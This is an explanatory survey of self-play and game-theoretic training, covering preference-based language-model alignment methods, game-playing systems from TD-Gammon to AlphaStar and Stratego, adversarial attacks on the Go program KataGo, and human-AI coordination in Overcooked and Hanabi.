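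With a learning rate that shrinks on a set schedule, the divergence between the equilibrium and the policy after $T$ updates is at most $8/(\tau^2(T+1))$. With $\tau=0.1$, this bound falls to 0.01 after about 80,000 updates. Unlike the guarantee for fictitious play, this one covers the latest policy, so a developer can keep one model and discard the earlier ones. The proof assumes that the algorithm can adjust each answer's probability separately and, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes, that the preference model is known.

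Munos and colleagues then tried a neural version on text summarization, using another language model, PaLM 2 Large, to compare the summaries. The opponent in training was a blend of the current model and the starting model. With a small share of the starting model in the blend, the trained model won 59 per cent of comparisons with a model trained by pure self-play and 84 per cent with one trained only against the starting model. It also won 60 per cent against a model trained on a conventional reward, but the researchers did not treat this result as a fair test because the two methods relied on different learned models of preference.

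### One model in place of two players

Training two models against each other takes twice the memory of training one and is often unstable. In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) prove that a preference game needs only one model. Two copies that start with the same policy and follow the same learning rule will always match. Each copy's reward for an answer is how often that answer beats the other copy's answers, so as long as the policies are identical, the rewards and updates are too. The second copy is therefore redundant.

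The learning rule has to be a no-regret rule. Regret is the extra reward that the best fixed policy in hindsight would have earned, and a no-regret rule is one whose regret per round shrinks to zero. If total regret after $T$ rounds is $\mathrm{Reg}(T)$, the average policy is within $2\,\mathrm{Reg}(T)/T$ of the equilibrium.

In practice, the model writes several answers to a prompt, a rater or preference model compares them in pairs, and each answer's reward is its win rate. If an answer beats two of the three others in its batch, its reward is 2/3. The same answer gets a lower reward as the model improves, because the other answers in the batch get better. Comparing every pair also takes more evaluations than scoring each answer with a reward model. For eight answers, it takes 28 comparisons instead of eight scores.

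Swamy and colleagues tested the method, Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), on small choice problems and simulated robots. With three options and cyclic preferences, SPO found the equilibrium almost exactly, whereas training on a reward model typically settled near a single option. In another test, a walking robot chose where to stop, and the preferences between stopping points ran in a cycle around a circle. The latest policy never settled, and its stopping point kept moving around the circle during training, but the robot's average behaviour matched what the researchers expected of the equilibrium. When the researchers flipped some preferences at random, SPO did noticeably worse than training on a reward model in some environments, probably because it had no learned model to average out the errors.

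None of these experiments involved language. *REBEL* (2024) describes the extension to language models, which requires at least two answers to every prompt.

### Self-play against a fixed set of texts

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) needs no rater because it always treats the dataset's answer as the winner. In *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) start with a model that has already learned from a set of prompts and good answers. The model writes its own answer to each prompt, and a new version learns to tell the dataset's answers from its predecessor's. The new version then becomes the next opponent, and the process repeats.

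Let $y$ be the dataset's answer and $y'$ the previous version's. The new version $p_\theta$ minimizes

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\ell\left(\lambda\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\theta_t}(y\mid x)}-\lambda\log\frac{p_\theta(y'\mid x)}{p_{\theta_t}(y'\mid x)}\right)\right],\qquad \ell(z)=\log(1+e^{-z})$$

where $p_{\theta_t}$ is the previous version and $\lambda$ controls the size of the change. The loss falls when the new version makes the dataset's answers more likely than its predecessor did, and the predecessor's own answers less likely.

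The same formula shows why improvement stops. Before any change, both logarithms are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Suppose the previous version already produces answers with the same probabilities as the dataset. Then $y$ and $y'$ come from the same distribution, so for any new version the two logarithmic terms have the same average, and their difference averages zero. Because $\ell$ is convex (it curves upwards), its average is at least its value at the average, $\ell(0)=\log 2$, so no change can lower the loss. Chen, Deng and colleagues prove that if the distributions differ, some choice of $\lambda$ leaves room for improvement.

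Under ideal conditions, the next version's probabilities are proportional to

$$p_{\theta_t}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{p_{\theta_t}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

With $\lambda=1$, the expression reduces to $p_{\text{data}}$, so one perfect round would be enough to reach it. With a larger $\lambda$, each round moves the model a smaller distance toward the same distribution. In Go, playing a stronger opponent can lead the program to moves that no human has shown it. SPIN's opponent also improves, but the target distribution stays fixed, and Chen, Deng and colleagues acknowledge that this limits how well the method can perform.

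Their main experiment used a model with 7 billion parameters and 50,000 prompts. Its average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16 over four rounds. The first round added 2.66 points, the second 1.32, and later gains approached zero, as the theory suggests. More passes of ordinary fine-tuning on the original data added no more than a point, so the method learned something from the data that ordinary fine-tuning had missed. The target answers came from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues generated with OpenAI's models rather than written by people, so the experiment shows a weaker model catching up with text from stronger ones.

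### Newer results on convergence

Nash-MD reaches the equilibrium of the penalized game, which generally differs from that of the original.

*Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) analyses optimistic multiplicative weights update, a method that works without the penalty. In each round, the method first adjusts the policy as if the opponent will repeat its last play, then corrects it using what the opponent actually does. The forecast damps the circling that ordinary updates produce. After an initial period, the latest policy approaches an equilibrium of the original game at a steady exponential rate, so each tenfold reduction in the duality gap takes about the same number of further updates. Each such reduction multiplies the total number of updates by about a hundred with standard mirror descent, and by about ten with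 EGPO, another method from 2025.

The theorem requires an equilibrium that gives every possible answer some probability. An answer that loses to all the others has zero probability in every equilibrium, so a single gibberish answer among the possible ones violates the condition. Even when the condition holds, the bound on the initial period typically grows with the inverse sixth power of the smallest equilibrium probability, so halving that probability multiplies the bound by 64. Chen, Zhou and colleagues also cite a 2024 proof that the latest policy can converge arbitrarily slowly under a broad class of methods, including this one, even in games with two actions.

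Most of these results assume that the learner is told how every answer would do against the opponent, but in training it receives results only for the answers it tries. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^{-1/4}) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (2026) studies this harder setting and obtains the rate in its title for the latest policy. At that rate, reducing the gap tenfold takes 10,000 times as many rounds.

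### Preferred answers that are wrong or unfair

Suppose there are only two possible answers, and 60 per cent of raters prefer a fluent wrong one to a correct one. The equilibrium gives the wrong answer every time. Its exploitability is zero, because the game contains no information about truth beyond what raters reward. Using a judge model adds the judge's own errors. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 150 comparisons prone to bias from length, formatting or tone. Without a grading rubric, the models' average accuracy ranged from 36 to 54 per cent.

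Equilibria also favour majorities, sometimes leaving everyone else much worse off. An answer that beats every other by majority vote is called a Condorcet winner. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that when one exists, the unpenalized equilibrium gives it all the probability. This happens whether the majority is 51 per cent or 99 per cent.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) simulates a case with three answers, R, G and B. Two groups rank them RGB, from best to worst, and three groups of the same size rank them BRG. Conventional reward training chose R almost every time, while a method based on maximal lotteries chose B. The paper counts this in favour of maximal lotteries, since three groups in five prefer B to both alternatives. But B is the last choice of the other two groups, and R is everyone's first or second choice, so anyone who wants a compromise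 has reason to prefer R. Reward training's choice also depends on which answers are compared in the training data, and it would favour B if most comparisons were between B and R.

With a KL penalty, the equilibrium policy still sometimes gives the minority's answer, but not in proportion to the minority's size. With two answers, a 60–40 split and a reference policy that uses both equally, it gives the majority's answer 73 per cent of the time at $\tau=0.1$ and more than 99 per cent at $\tau=0.02$. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* that no payoff that is a smooth, learnable function of the pairwise preferences can guarantee in general that the equilibrium matches a chosen target, such as each group's share.

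They also prove that the Condorcet winner remains the equilibrium whenever the payoffs favor the majority's choice in every pairwise comparison. This makes the method robust, because a preference model can badly misestimate the size of a majority without changing the result. For the same reason, the result reveals little about how divided people are.

Votes leave out strength of feeling as well. Suppose 51 people value answer A at 0.6 and B at 0.5, while 49 value A at 0 and B at 1. A wins the vote, but average satisfaction is about 0.31 with A and 0.75 with B. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure the worst such loss by dividing the highest average satisfaction any policy could achieve by the average under the policy a method produces. The worst-case ratio for Nash learning is about $\beta/2$, where $\beta$ measures how consistently people choose the answer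 they value more. No method based on pairwise comparisons can guarantee a lower ratio, but Nash learning can still fall far short of the highest achievable average. Reward-based training has a ratio of at least about $\beta$, and with a KL constraint the ratio can be exponential in $\beta$ or unbounded, depending on which pairs people compare.

### From single answers to conversations

Most of this work compares two complete answers to one prompt, so the opponent supplies a rival answer and never replies to the model.

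The proofs can cover longer exchanges. Swamy and colleagues let a rater compare whole sequences of actions, and the rater's preference doesn't have to be a sum of scores for each step. For example, a rater could reject an otherwise helpful conversation because of one insult. For an idealized version of SPO, the average policy after $T$ updates is within $8H\sqrt{\log|A|/T}$ of the equilibrium, where $H$ is the number of steps and $|A|$ is the number of choices at each step. If each step is one token from a vocabulary of 100,000, and preferences run from −1 to 1, a ten-token answer needs about 7 million updates to come within 0.1, and a thousand-token conversation needs about 74 billion. These are worst-case figures. They also assume a separate, exact update for every possible opening of the conversation, which is why practical systems use a neural network to generalize from the few that occur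 in training.

In 2024, Lior Shani and colleagues introduced MTPO, a method for multi-turn conversations. Its latest policy provably converges to the penalized equilibrium, but the guaranteed speed depends on the smallest non-zero probability in the reference policy. If the reference policy gives some probability to each of the $10^{50}$ possible ten-token replies, the smallest probability is at most $10^{-50}$.

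Someone also has to play the other side of the conversation. Two versions of a tutor that start with the same question will soon get different replies, because the student responds to what each tutor says. If a user simulator supplies those replies, the equilibrium is a policy that raters prefer in conversations with that simulator. The theorem holds even if the simulator is unrealistic, for example if the simulated student understands every explanation the first time.

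## The record in board, card and video games

The proofs above mostly don't cover the programs in this section, which use neural networks or simplified versions of their games. The evidence that these programs play well is their record against people and other programs.

### TD-Gammon

In backgammon, two players roll dice and race their checkers around a board. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a neural network that learned the game by playing both sides. On each turn, the network estimates the expected result from every position that a legal move could reach, and the program plays the move with the best estimate for the side whose turn it is. The network's weights start out random, so the first games can last several thousand turns, compared with 50 to 60 in normal human play.

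After each move, the training rule pulls earlier estimates towards the latest one:

$$w_{t+1}-w_t=\alpha\,(Y_{t+1}-Y_t)\sum_{k=1}^{t}\lambda^{t-k}\nabla_w Y_k$$

Here $Y_t$ is the estimate for the position at time $t$, $w$ denotes the network's weights and $\alpha$ is a small learning rate. The gradient $\nabla_w Y_k$ is the direction in which changing the weights raises the estimate $Y_k$ fastest, and $\lambda$ controls how far back the correction reaches. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.7 and White's estimated chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.6 after a move. The rule raises the estimate for the position just before the move, and also those for the two positions before that, with weights of 0.7 and then 0.49. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the next estimate. This ties the estimates to real outcomes, whereas Samuel had to fix the value of a piece by hand.

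A network given only the raw board position reached a strong intermediate level after 200,000 games, about equal to Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from recorded expert games. Tesauro then added the earlier program's handcrafted features, such as the strength of a blockade. TD-Gammon 1.0 lost by 13 points over 51 games against three leading players. Version 2.1, with more training and a search two moves deep, lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point. TD-Gammon's analysis also led experts to largely abandon an opening move they had favoured for 30 years.

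Tesauro thought the dice were a large part of the explanation. They took games into positions the network would not have chosen, so it learned about more of the game. They also helped even random play eventually produce a winner, which gave the network a result to learn from. In a game without chance, a program that plays itself may see only a narrow range of positions and settle on a terrible strategy that works well enough against itself. Tesauro noted that this had happened in checkers and Go, and expected such games to need added randomness.

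### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go in 2017 without human games, and AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Both programs add randomness to their choice of moves in training, and both combine a network with a search through possible continuations. One cycle of AlphaZero's training works as follows:

1. The network takes a position $s$ and returns a probability $P(s,a)$ for each legal move $a$, along with a predicted result $v$ between −1 for a loss and 1 for a win.
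2. Before each move, the program explores 800 lines of play. At each position along a line, it follows the move with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a)+c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the average predicted result after that move so far, $N$ counts visits and $c$ sets the amount of exploration. The line stops at a position that the search has not reached before. The network predicts the result from there, and the search adds the prediction to the average for every move on the line.

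3. The program picks a move with a probability proportional to its number of visits. When the game ends, it stores each position with the visit proportions $\pi$ and the final result $z$.
4. Training adjusts the network to reduce $(z-v)^2-\sum_a\pi(a)\log P(s,a)$, with a small penalty on large weights. The adjusted network then plays the next games.

Suppose the network gives a capture a probability of 60 per cent and a retreat 10 per cent, but the search finds that the capture loses the queen. If 500 of the 800 lines searched start with the retreat, the network is then trained to give the retreat a probability of 62.5 per cent. The network thus learns from its own play with search, which is stronger than its play without it.

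AlphaGo Zero generated its games with the best network so far, and a new network replaced it only after winning at least 55 per cent of 400 test games. AlphaZero dropped the test and always played the latest network against itself. Neither chess nor Go has hidden information, so there is some theoretical support for using only the latest network.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that the program AlphaZero reached superhuman play in chess, shogi and Go within 24 hours, starting from random moves and knowing only the rules. For the chess run, 5,000 of Google's specialised processors generated 44 million games. AlphaZero then played 100 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, winning 28 and drawing 72. It searched about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes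 that AlphaZero slightly outperformed AlphaGo Zero at Go even though it did not use the symmetries of the Go board, which give several equivalent versions of every position.

### Poker and regret minimisation

In games with hidden cards, opponents can exploit predictable play. Suppose a pot holds one chip, and a player who knows whether her hand will win can bet one more. Half of her hands are winners. If she bets only with winning hands, her opponent folds to every bet and she gains nothing from betting. If she bets with every hand, he can call each time and profit from her bluffs. At equilibrium, she bets all her winning hands and a random half of her losing ones, so one bet in three is a bluff. If he calls, he loses one chip two times in three and wins two chips the other time, so on average he does no better than by folding. He calls half the time, so her bluffs also break even. Always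 betting her losing hands, or never betting them, would not protect her as well.

The main method for finding such mixtures is counterfactual regret minimisation, which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007. It is a form of self-play in which the program keeps a running total for every action at every decision:

1. For each possible action, compute how much more it would have earned than the current policy did, given how the opponent plays.
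2. Weight the difference by the probability that the cards and the opponent's choices lead to this decision, and add it to the action's total.
3. In the next round, choose each action with a probability proportional to its total, ignoring negative totals.

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who throws rock against paper scores −1. Paper would have scored 0 and scissors 1, so the player's regret is 1 for not throwing paper and 2 for not throwing scissors. The player next chooses between them in proportion to these regrets, throwing paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3. In poker, the regret for the whole game is at most the sum of the positive regrets at the separate decisions. The average regret per round at each decision shrinks toward zero, so in a two-player zero-sum game the average policy approaches an equilibrium.

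Full-sized no-limit poker has too many decisions for a program to keep totals for all of them. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's Libratus first solved a simplified version, which grouped similar hands and bet sizes. During a match, it recalculated the later part of each hand in more detail. Overnight, it worked out responses to bet sizes its opponents had used that were missing from the simplified version. In 2017 it beat four professionals by an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand over 120,000 two-player hands.

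Their next program, Pluribus, played six-player poker, where equilibrium play no longer guarantees a player anything. It trained by self-play for eight days on a single 64-core server. In its main test it played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time and won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25 thousandths. Pluribus succeeded where the proofs don't apply, but poker, unlike Diplomacy, gives players little room to form alliances.

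### OpenAI Five

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, during which each hero makes about 20,000 decisions, and each team sees only the area near its own units. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) trained one network and used a copy of it for each hero, so the network played alongside copies of itself as well as against them. The latest network played itself in 80 per cent of training games and older versions in the other 20 per cent.

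Dota 2 games are so long that a reward for winning alone comes too late to be much help. The researchers therefore used their own knowledge of the game to choose additional rewards for events such as collecting resources, and subtracted the other team's rewards to keep the game zero-sum. Scripts, not the network, decided which items to buy, and only 17 of the game's 117 heroes were available.

Training took ten months and about 770 petaflop/s-days of computation, where one petaflop/s-day is a day's work at $10^{15}$ operations per second. In April 2019 the system beat the world champions, OG, by two games to none. OpenAI then opened it to the public for four days, and it won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 games, or 99.0 per cent excluding the 3,140 that the human side abandoned. Twenty-nine teams beat it, winning 42 games between them.

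### AlphaStar's league

In the strategy game StarCraft II, players build an economy and an army without seeing most of what their opponent does. Some strategies form cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues trained DeepMind's AlphaStar in a league of 12 learning agents. The league also kept frozen copies of these agents from different points in training, and by the end it held almost 900 players.

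| Agents in training | Opponents | When the league stores a copy | Return to the starting network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 main agents, one for each of the game's races | Current main agents in 35% of games, all stored players in 50%, and in 15% old main agents they can no longer beat or past main exploiters | At regular intervals | Never |
| 3 main exploiters | Current main agents, or sometimes their older versions if the exploiter wins less than 20% of games | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or at a time limit | After every stored copy |
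| 6 league exploiters | All stored players | After beating every stored player in over 70% of games, or at a time limit | With 25% probability after a stored copy |

The main agents are the ones that eventually play people. Main exploiters look for weaknesses in the current main agents, and league exploiters look for strategies that no stored player can beat. An exploiter doesn't have to be a good all-round player, because it only has to expose a weakness that the main agents can then train against.

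Ordinary fictitious self-play would draw all the stored players equally often and waste many games on opponents the learner always beats. The league instead favours difficult opponents. If the learner beats stored player $B$ with probability $w_B$, it meets $B$ with probability

$$\frac{(1-w_B)^k}{\sum_{C}(1-w_C)^k}$$

where the sum covers all the candidates and a larger $k$ concentrates play on the hardest. With $k=2$ and three opponents that the learner beats 90, 50 and 20 per cent of the time, it meets them in about 1, 28 and 71 per cent of games. An opponent so strong that the learner never wins can teach it little, so main exploiters and struggling main agents use $w_B(1-w_B)$ in place of $(1-w_B)^k$. The same three opponents then get 18, 50 and 32 per cent.

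AlphaStar also depended on human data. All the agents started from networks that had imitated 971,000 human replays, and a KL penalty then discouraged them from straying far from human play. Main agents also received rewards in some games for following a build order from a human replay. According to Vinyals and colleagues, this mattered because an agent that has learned to fight with ground units does worse when it first tries aircraft, and random exploration is very unlikely to find the thousands of correct actions that make aircraft worthwhile.

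League training lasted 44 days. The final agents played anonymously on the game's official servers, where they reached Grandmaster level, the top league, with all three races and ranked above 99.8 per cent of human players. The imitation networks alone ranked above 84 per cent of players.

### Stratego

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and then tries to capture the other's flag. Each player has more than $10^{33}$ possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em. The search methods behind Libratus have to account for every hand the opponent could hold, so they are impractical for Stratego.

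Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, trained DeepMind's DeepNash without search. To keep self-play from cycling through strategies, they modified the game so that a player loses reward for choosing an action more often than a reference policy does and gains reward when the opponent does so. Training in the modified game converges to a policy that depends on the reference. That policy becomes the new reference, and the process repeats. In an idealised version, these policies provably approach an equilibrium of the original game.

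In the researchers' example, matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match and the other if they differ. At equilibrium both choose heads half the time. The starting reference policy chooses heads 99.9 per cent of the time, and the first stage settles at 89.6 per cent heads for one player and 26.3 per cent for the other. Working through the second stage gives about 47 and 39 per cent. In language-model training the reference policy usually stays fixed, so the pull towards the starting point remains.

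DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on the Gravon website and came third in its all-time rankings. The system also used rules at play time to remove unlikely moves and clear mistakes.

*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) reports a much stronger program, Ataraxos, which trains against its current self. A penalty keeps its choice of moves close to random at first. Both the penalty and the size of the updates shrink during training, which reduces the circling without averaging past policies. A second network learns to predict the opponent's hidden pieces, and the program uses those predictions to search ahead before each move.

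Ataraxos played Pim Niemeijer, a four-time Stratego world champion, over three weeks and won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer could study its play between games, while Ataraxos did not adapt to him. Its main training run took 163 million games and one week on 16 graphics processors. The researchers estimate that this was a thirtieth of the games and about a five-hundredth of the computation used to train DeepNash. A better learning method can therefore replace a great deal of computation, but 163 million games is still far more than any person could play.

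### What the systems needed besides self-play

All these programs trained in a simulator that followed the rules of the real game exactly or almost exactly. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) checked their simulator of Generals.io, an online war game, by replaying 10,000 ranked games in it. The board matched the official one on every cell at every turn. No equivalent check exists for a simulated customer or student, because a real person could have answered the same sentence in many ways.

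Simulators are also fast. The Generals.io simulator runs more than 40 million game turns a second on one graphics processor, and AlphaStar's developers ran 16,000 matches at once for each learning agent. A language model needs far more computation to produce one turn of a conversation, so a training run of comparable length would cost much more.

Every game also ends with an undisputed result, but a learner has to reach that result often enough to learn from it. In Generals.io, two beginners making random moves on a full-sized map rarely capture each other's base. Straka and colleagues solved this by starting the bases a few cells apart and increasing the distance as the learner improved. OpenAI Five used extra rewards for the same purpose, and AlphaStar used human replays. Both methods added human judgement to games that already had a clear winner.

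### Removing one ingredient and training again

These case reports show that a combination of methods was enough to produce a strong player. Showing which methods were necessary would require removing one and repeating the training, and few projects had the resources to do that at full scale. Berner and colleagues acknowledge that they settled many details of OpenAI Five, some of them large, without full tests of this kind. They did train a second agent from scratch with the final code. It used about a fifth of the computation and beat the original in over 98 per cent of games, so much of the original computation went into developing the system while it trained. But the second run kept all the main methods, so it didn't show which of them were necessary.

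AlphaStar's developers tested parts of its training method in shorter runs on one map with one race. Main agents trained alone, on a mixture of current and past opponents, reached an Elo rating of 1,540 when tested against a set of opponents. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. Training only against current agents gave almost the same rating as the mixture, 1,519, but the resulting agent won only 46 per cent of games on average against whichever past version it did worst against, compared with about 70 per cent for the agent trained on the mixture. Training against past opponents therefore mainly prevented forgetting, an effect the Elo rating alone would not have shown.

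Without human data, AlphaStar's rating was 149, below the 418 of StarCraft's built-in "Very Easy" opponent. Human data was therefore essential within the budget of the test, but nobody knows what a much longer run of self-play alone would have produced. Short runs tend to exaggerate the value of a shortcut. Straka and colleagues, for example, compared agents with and without extra rewards for progress. The extra rewards gave a lead of 150 Elo points after 24 hours, equivalent to winning about 70 per cent of games, but only 90 points after 48 hours.

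The final Generals.io agent trained only against its current network, with wins and losses as its only reward. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players, one by 189 games to 67 and the other by 32 to 18. So superhuman play doesn't always require a population of opponents, even with hidden information. The researchers did not train a matching agent with a population, so the experiment doesn't show whether one would have helped. They did test another kind of memory, a running average of the network's weights over roughly the last thousand updates. This averaged network played better than the latest one, by 65 Elo points on average once the earliest, weakest weights had faded from it.

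Outside groups rarely have the resources to repeat the largest experiments. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes a league modelled on AlphaStar's, with five learning agents, that generated games at 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed and learned from them at 1/30. If a copy this small performs worse than the original, the cause could be the method or the smaller amount of computation.

Wins against people also don't measure how exploitable a program is. AlphaStar's opponents did not know whom they were playing, and Vinyals and colleagues note that the matches do not directly test how well it would withstand repeated attempts to exploit it. Niemeijer had 20 games to look for a weakness in Ataraxos, and the public had four days to look for one in OpenAI Five. A program trained to find weaknesses can search for much longer. Researchers used this approach to find a way to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program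 trained much like AlphaZero.

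## Game agents tested against strangers and people

KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, and its training had taken the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one graphics processor. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, an adversary, solely to beat KataGo.

### An attack on KataGo

The adversary started as a random network and trained by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. Like AlphaZero, it searched ahead before each move, but it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers therefore had to be able to run that network on any position, but they did not need to see its weights. An untrained player would lose every game to the full program, so training began against an early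 version. Whenever the adversary won often enough, the researchers switched to a stronger version or let KataGo search more.

The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, then passed as well, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. When the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, this adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

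They then trained a new adversary against the repaired program, using about 14 per cent as much computation as KataGo's own training. This one lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and captures the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo's network typically predicts a win with over 99 per cent confidence, often until one move before the capture. The attack also works without the passing rule:

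| Lines of play KataGo searches per move | Test games | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 lines per move. Extra search helps, but it is not a practical defence because searching 10 million lines takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

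The adversary loses to amateur Go players, but people can copy its method. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server more than 90 per cent of the time.

### Why strong play can hide large weaknesses

Exploitability depends only on the worst opponent. A program that beats 999 opponents out of 1,000 and always loses to the last one therefore has a nearly perfect average score and the highest possible exploitability. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the adversary's 97.3 per cent win rate is an average reward of about 0.95. Against equilibrium play, its average reward over the two colours could not exceed 0.

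If KataGo's copies never build rings in self-play, they lose no games by misjudging rings, so training does not correct the mistake. Self-play does remove weaknesses that a copy can easily find, so those that remain tend to be obscure.

KataGo beats professionals, the adversary beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the adversary. This cycle weakens the hope, suggested by the spinning-top picture, that cycles mostly disappear among very strong players. It does not contradict the proofs for games like Go, which assume exact best responses.

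### Three attempts at a repair

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from positions where the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a KataGo network searching only 32 lines per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47 per cent of games against the same network when the network searched 4,096 lines per move.

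Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions of KataGo. A new ring attack won 65 per cent of games against the network of December 2023. Another adversary beat the same network with an unrelated trick that led it to give away two stones needlessly. KataGo's developers added examples of both attacks to the training games, but another ring attack still won 56 per cent of games against the network of May 2024, even when KataGo searched 65,536 lines per move.

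For nine rounds, the researchers also trained KataGo against each new adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries, but the last one still won 42 per cent of games at 65,536 lines. A separately trained adversary won 81 per cent at 512 lines but only 4 per cent at 4,096, so the defence made attacks harder. The researchers then replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small patches of the board, with a transformer, the type of network used in language models. A ring attack won 78 per cent of games against that program too.

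Changing the network did not remove the weakness, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes it, though they do not rule out that a deeper transformer would fix it. They suggest trying PSRO or DeepNash's method but tested neither. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them.

### Self-play partners in Overcooked

A game-playing program usually benefits when an unfamiliar opponent makes mistakes, but it does worse when an unfamiliar partner makes them. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small games. In the competitive game, the program chooses the option that guarantees it at least 3 points, and it gets 7 because the person makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, it chooses an option worth 8 points if the person plays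 the best reply, but the person doesn't, and both get 1.

The researchers tested the idea in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen and score points for each onion soup they deliver. Some agents trained by self-play, and others trained in a population of agents that learned together. A third group began with self-play and gradually switched to training with a human model, a network that had learned to imitate recorded games between people.

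Sixty people each played with one type of agent in five kitchens. The agents trained with the human model scored significantly higher overall than either alternative. They did best in three kitchens and about as well as the best alternative in the other two. Their advantage was larger in tests with a simulated person, perhaps because real people learned to work around the self-play agents' habits. In one kitchen, a self-play agent used only one of the two pots and waited for the person to serve from it while the person filled the other. In another, self-play agents acted as if everyone would walk around the kitchen in the same direction, and kept colliding with people until they gave way.

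The human model's errors may have helped simply by exposing agents to more situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, because the population-trained agents also did badly with people. But agents that learn together for a shared reward tend to adopt the same habits, so that population may not have been varied enough to test the idea. Relying on a model of a person can also do harm. A planning program that relied on the human model got stuck in loops with a simulated partner that behaved differently. User simulators carry the same risk.

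### Hanabi and Other-Play

In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own. They give each other limited hints about colour and rank as they work together to build five stacks of cards, for a maximum score of 25. Self-play agents score very high, partly by inventing private codes. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of hinting "blue" to tell a partner to play the first card from the left. A partner who has not learned the code will play the wrong card. Researchers measure this problem with cross-play, in which they pair separately trained agents.

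Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, proposed a training method that makes such codes useless. They explain it with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Each self-play agent settles on one of the nine, so two agents trained separately match about one time in nine and average 0.11 points. Both would do better to choose the tenth lever, because it is the only one they can tell apart from the rest.

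Other-Play finds this answer by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\,J\big(\pi^1,\phi(\pi^2)\big)$$

where $J$ is the team's average reward, $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ are the two players' policies, and $\Phi$ is the set of relabellings that leave the game unchanged. In Hanabi, these are the 120 ways of rearranging the five colours, as *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) explains. In training, each player sees the game under its own random relabelling. A hint of "blue" may reach the partner as "red" in one game and "green" in the next, so a code that depends on a particular colour no longer works.

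Hu and colleagues found that Other-Play agents scored higher than self-play agents when paired with independently trained partners and, in preliminary tests, with people. They also proved that if both developers use Other-Play, neither can improve the expected result by switching to another training method. The proof assumes that labels carry no meaning, but people often use labels to coordinate. If one of the nine levers were red, for example, two people might both choose it. The method also needs a list of the game's symmetries. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) note in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* that this list is hard to compute. They got competitive results without one by training a series of agents, each to respond to the agent one level below.

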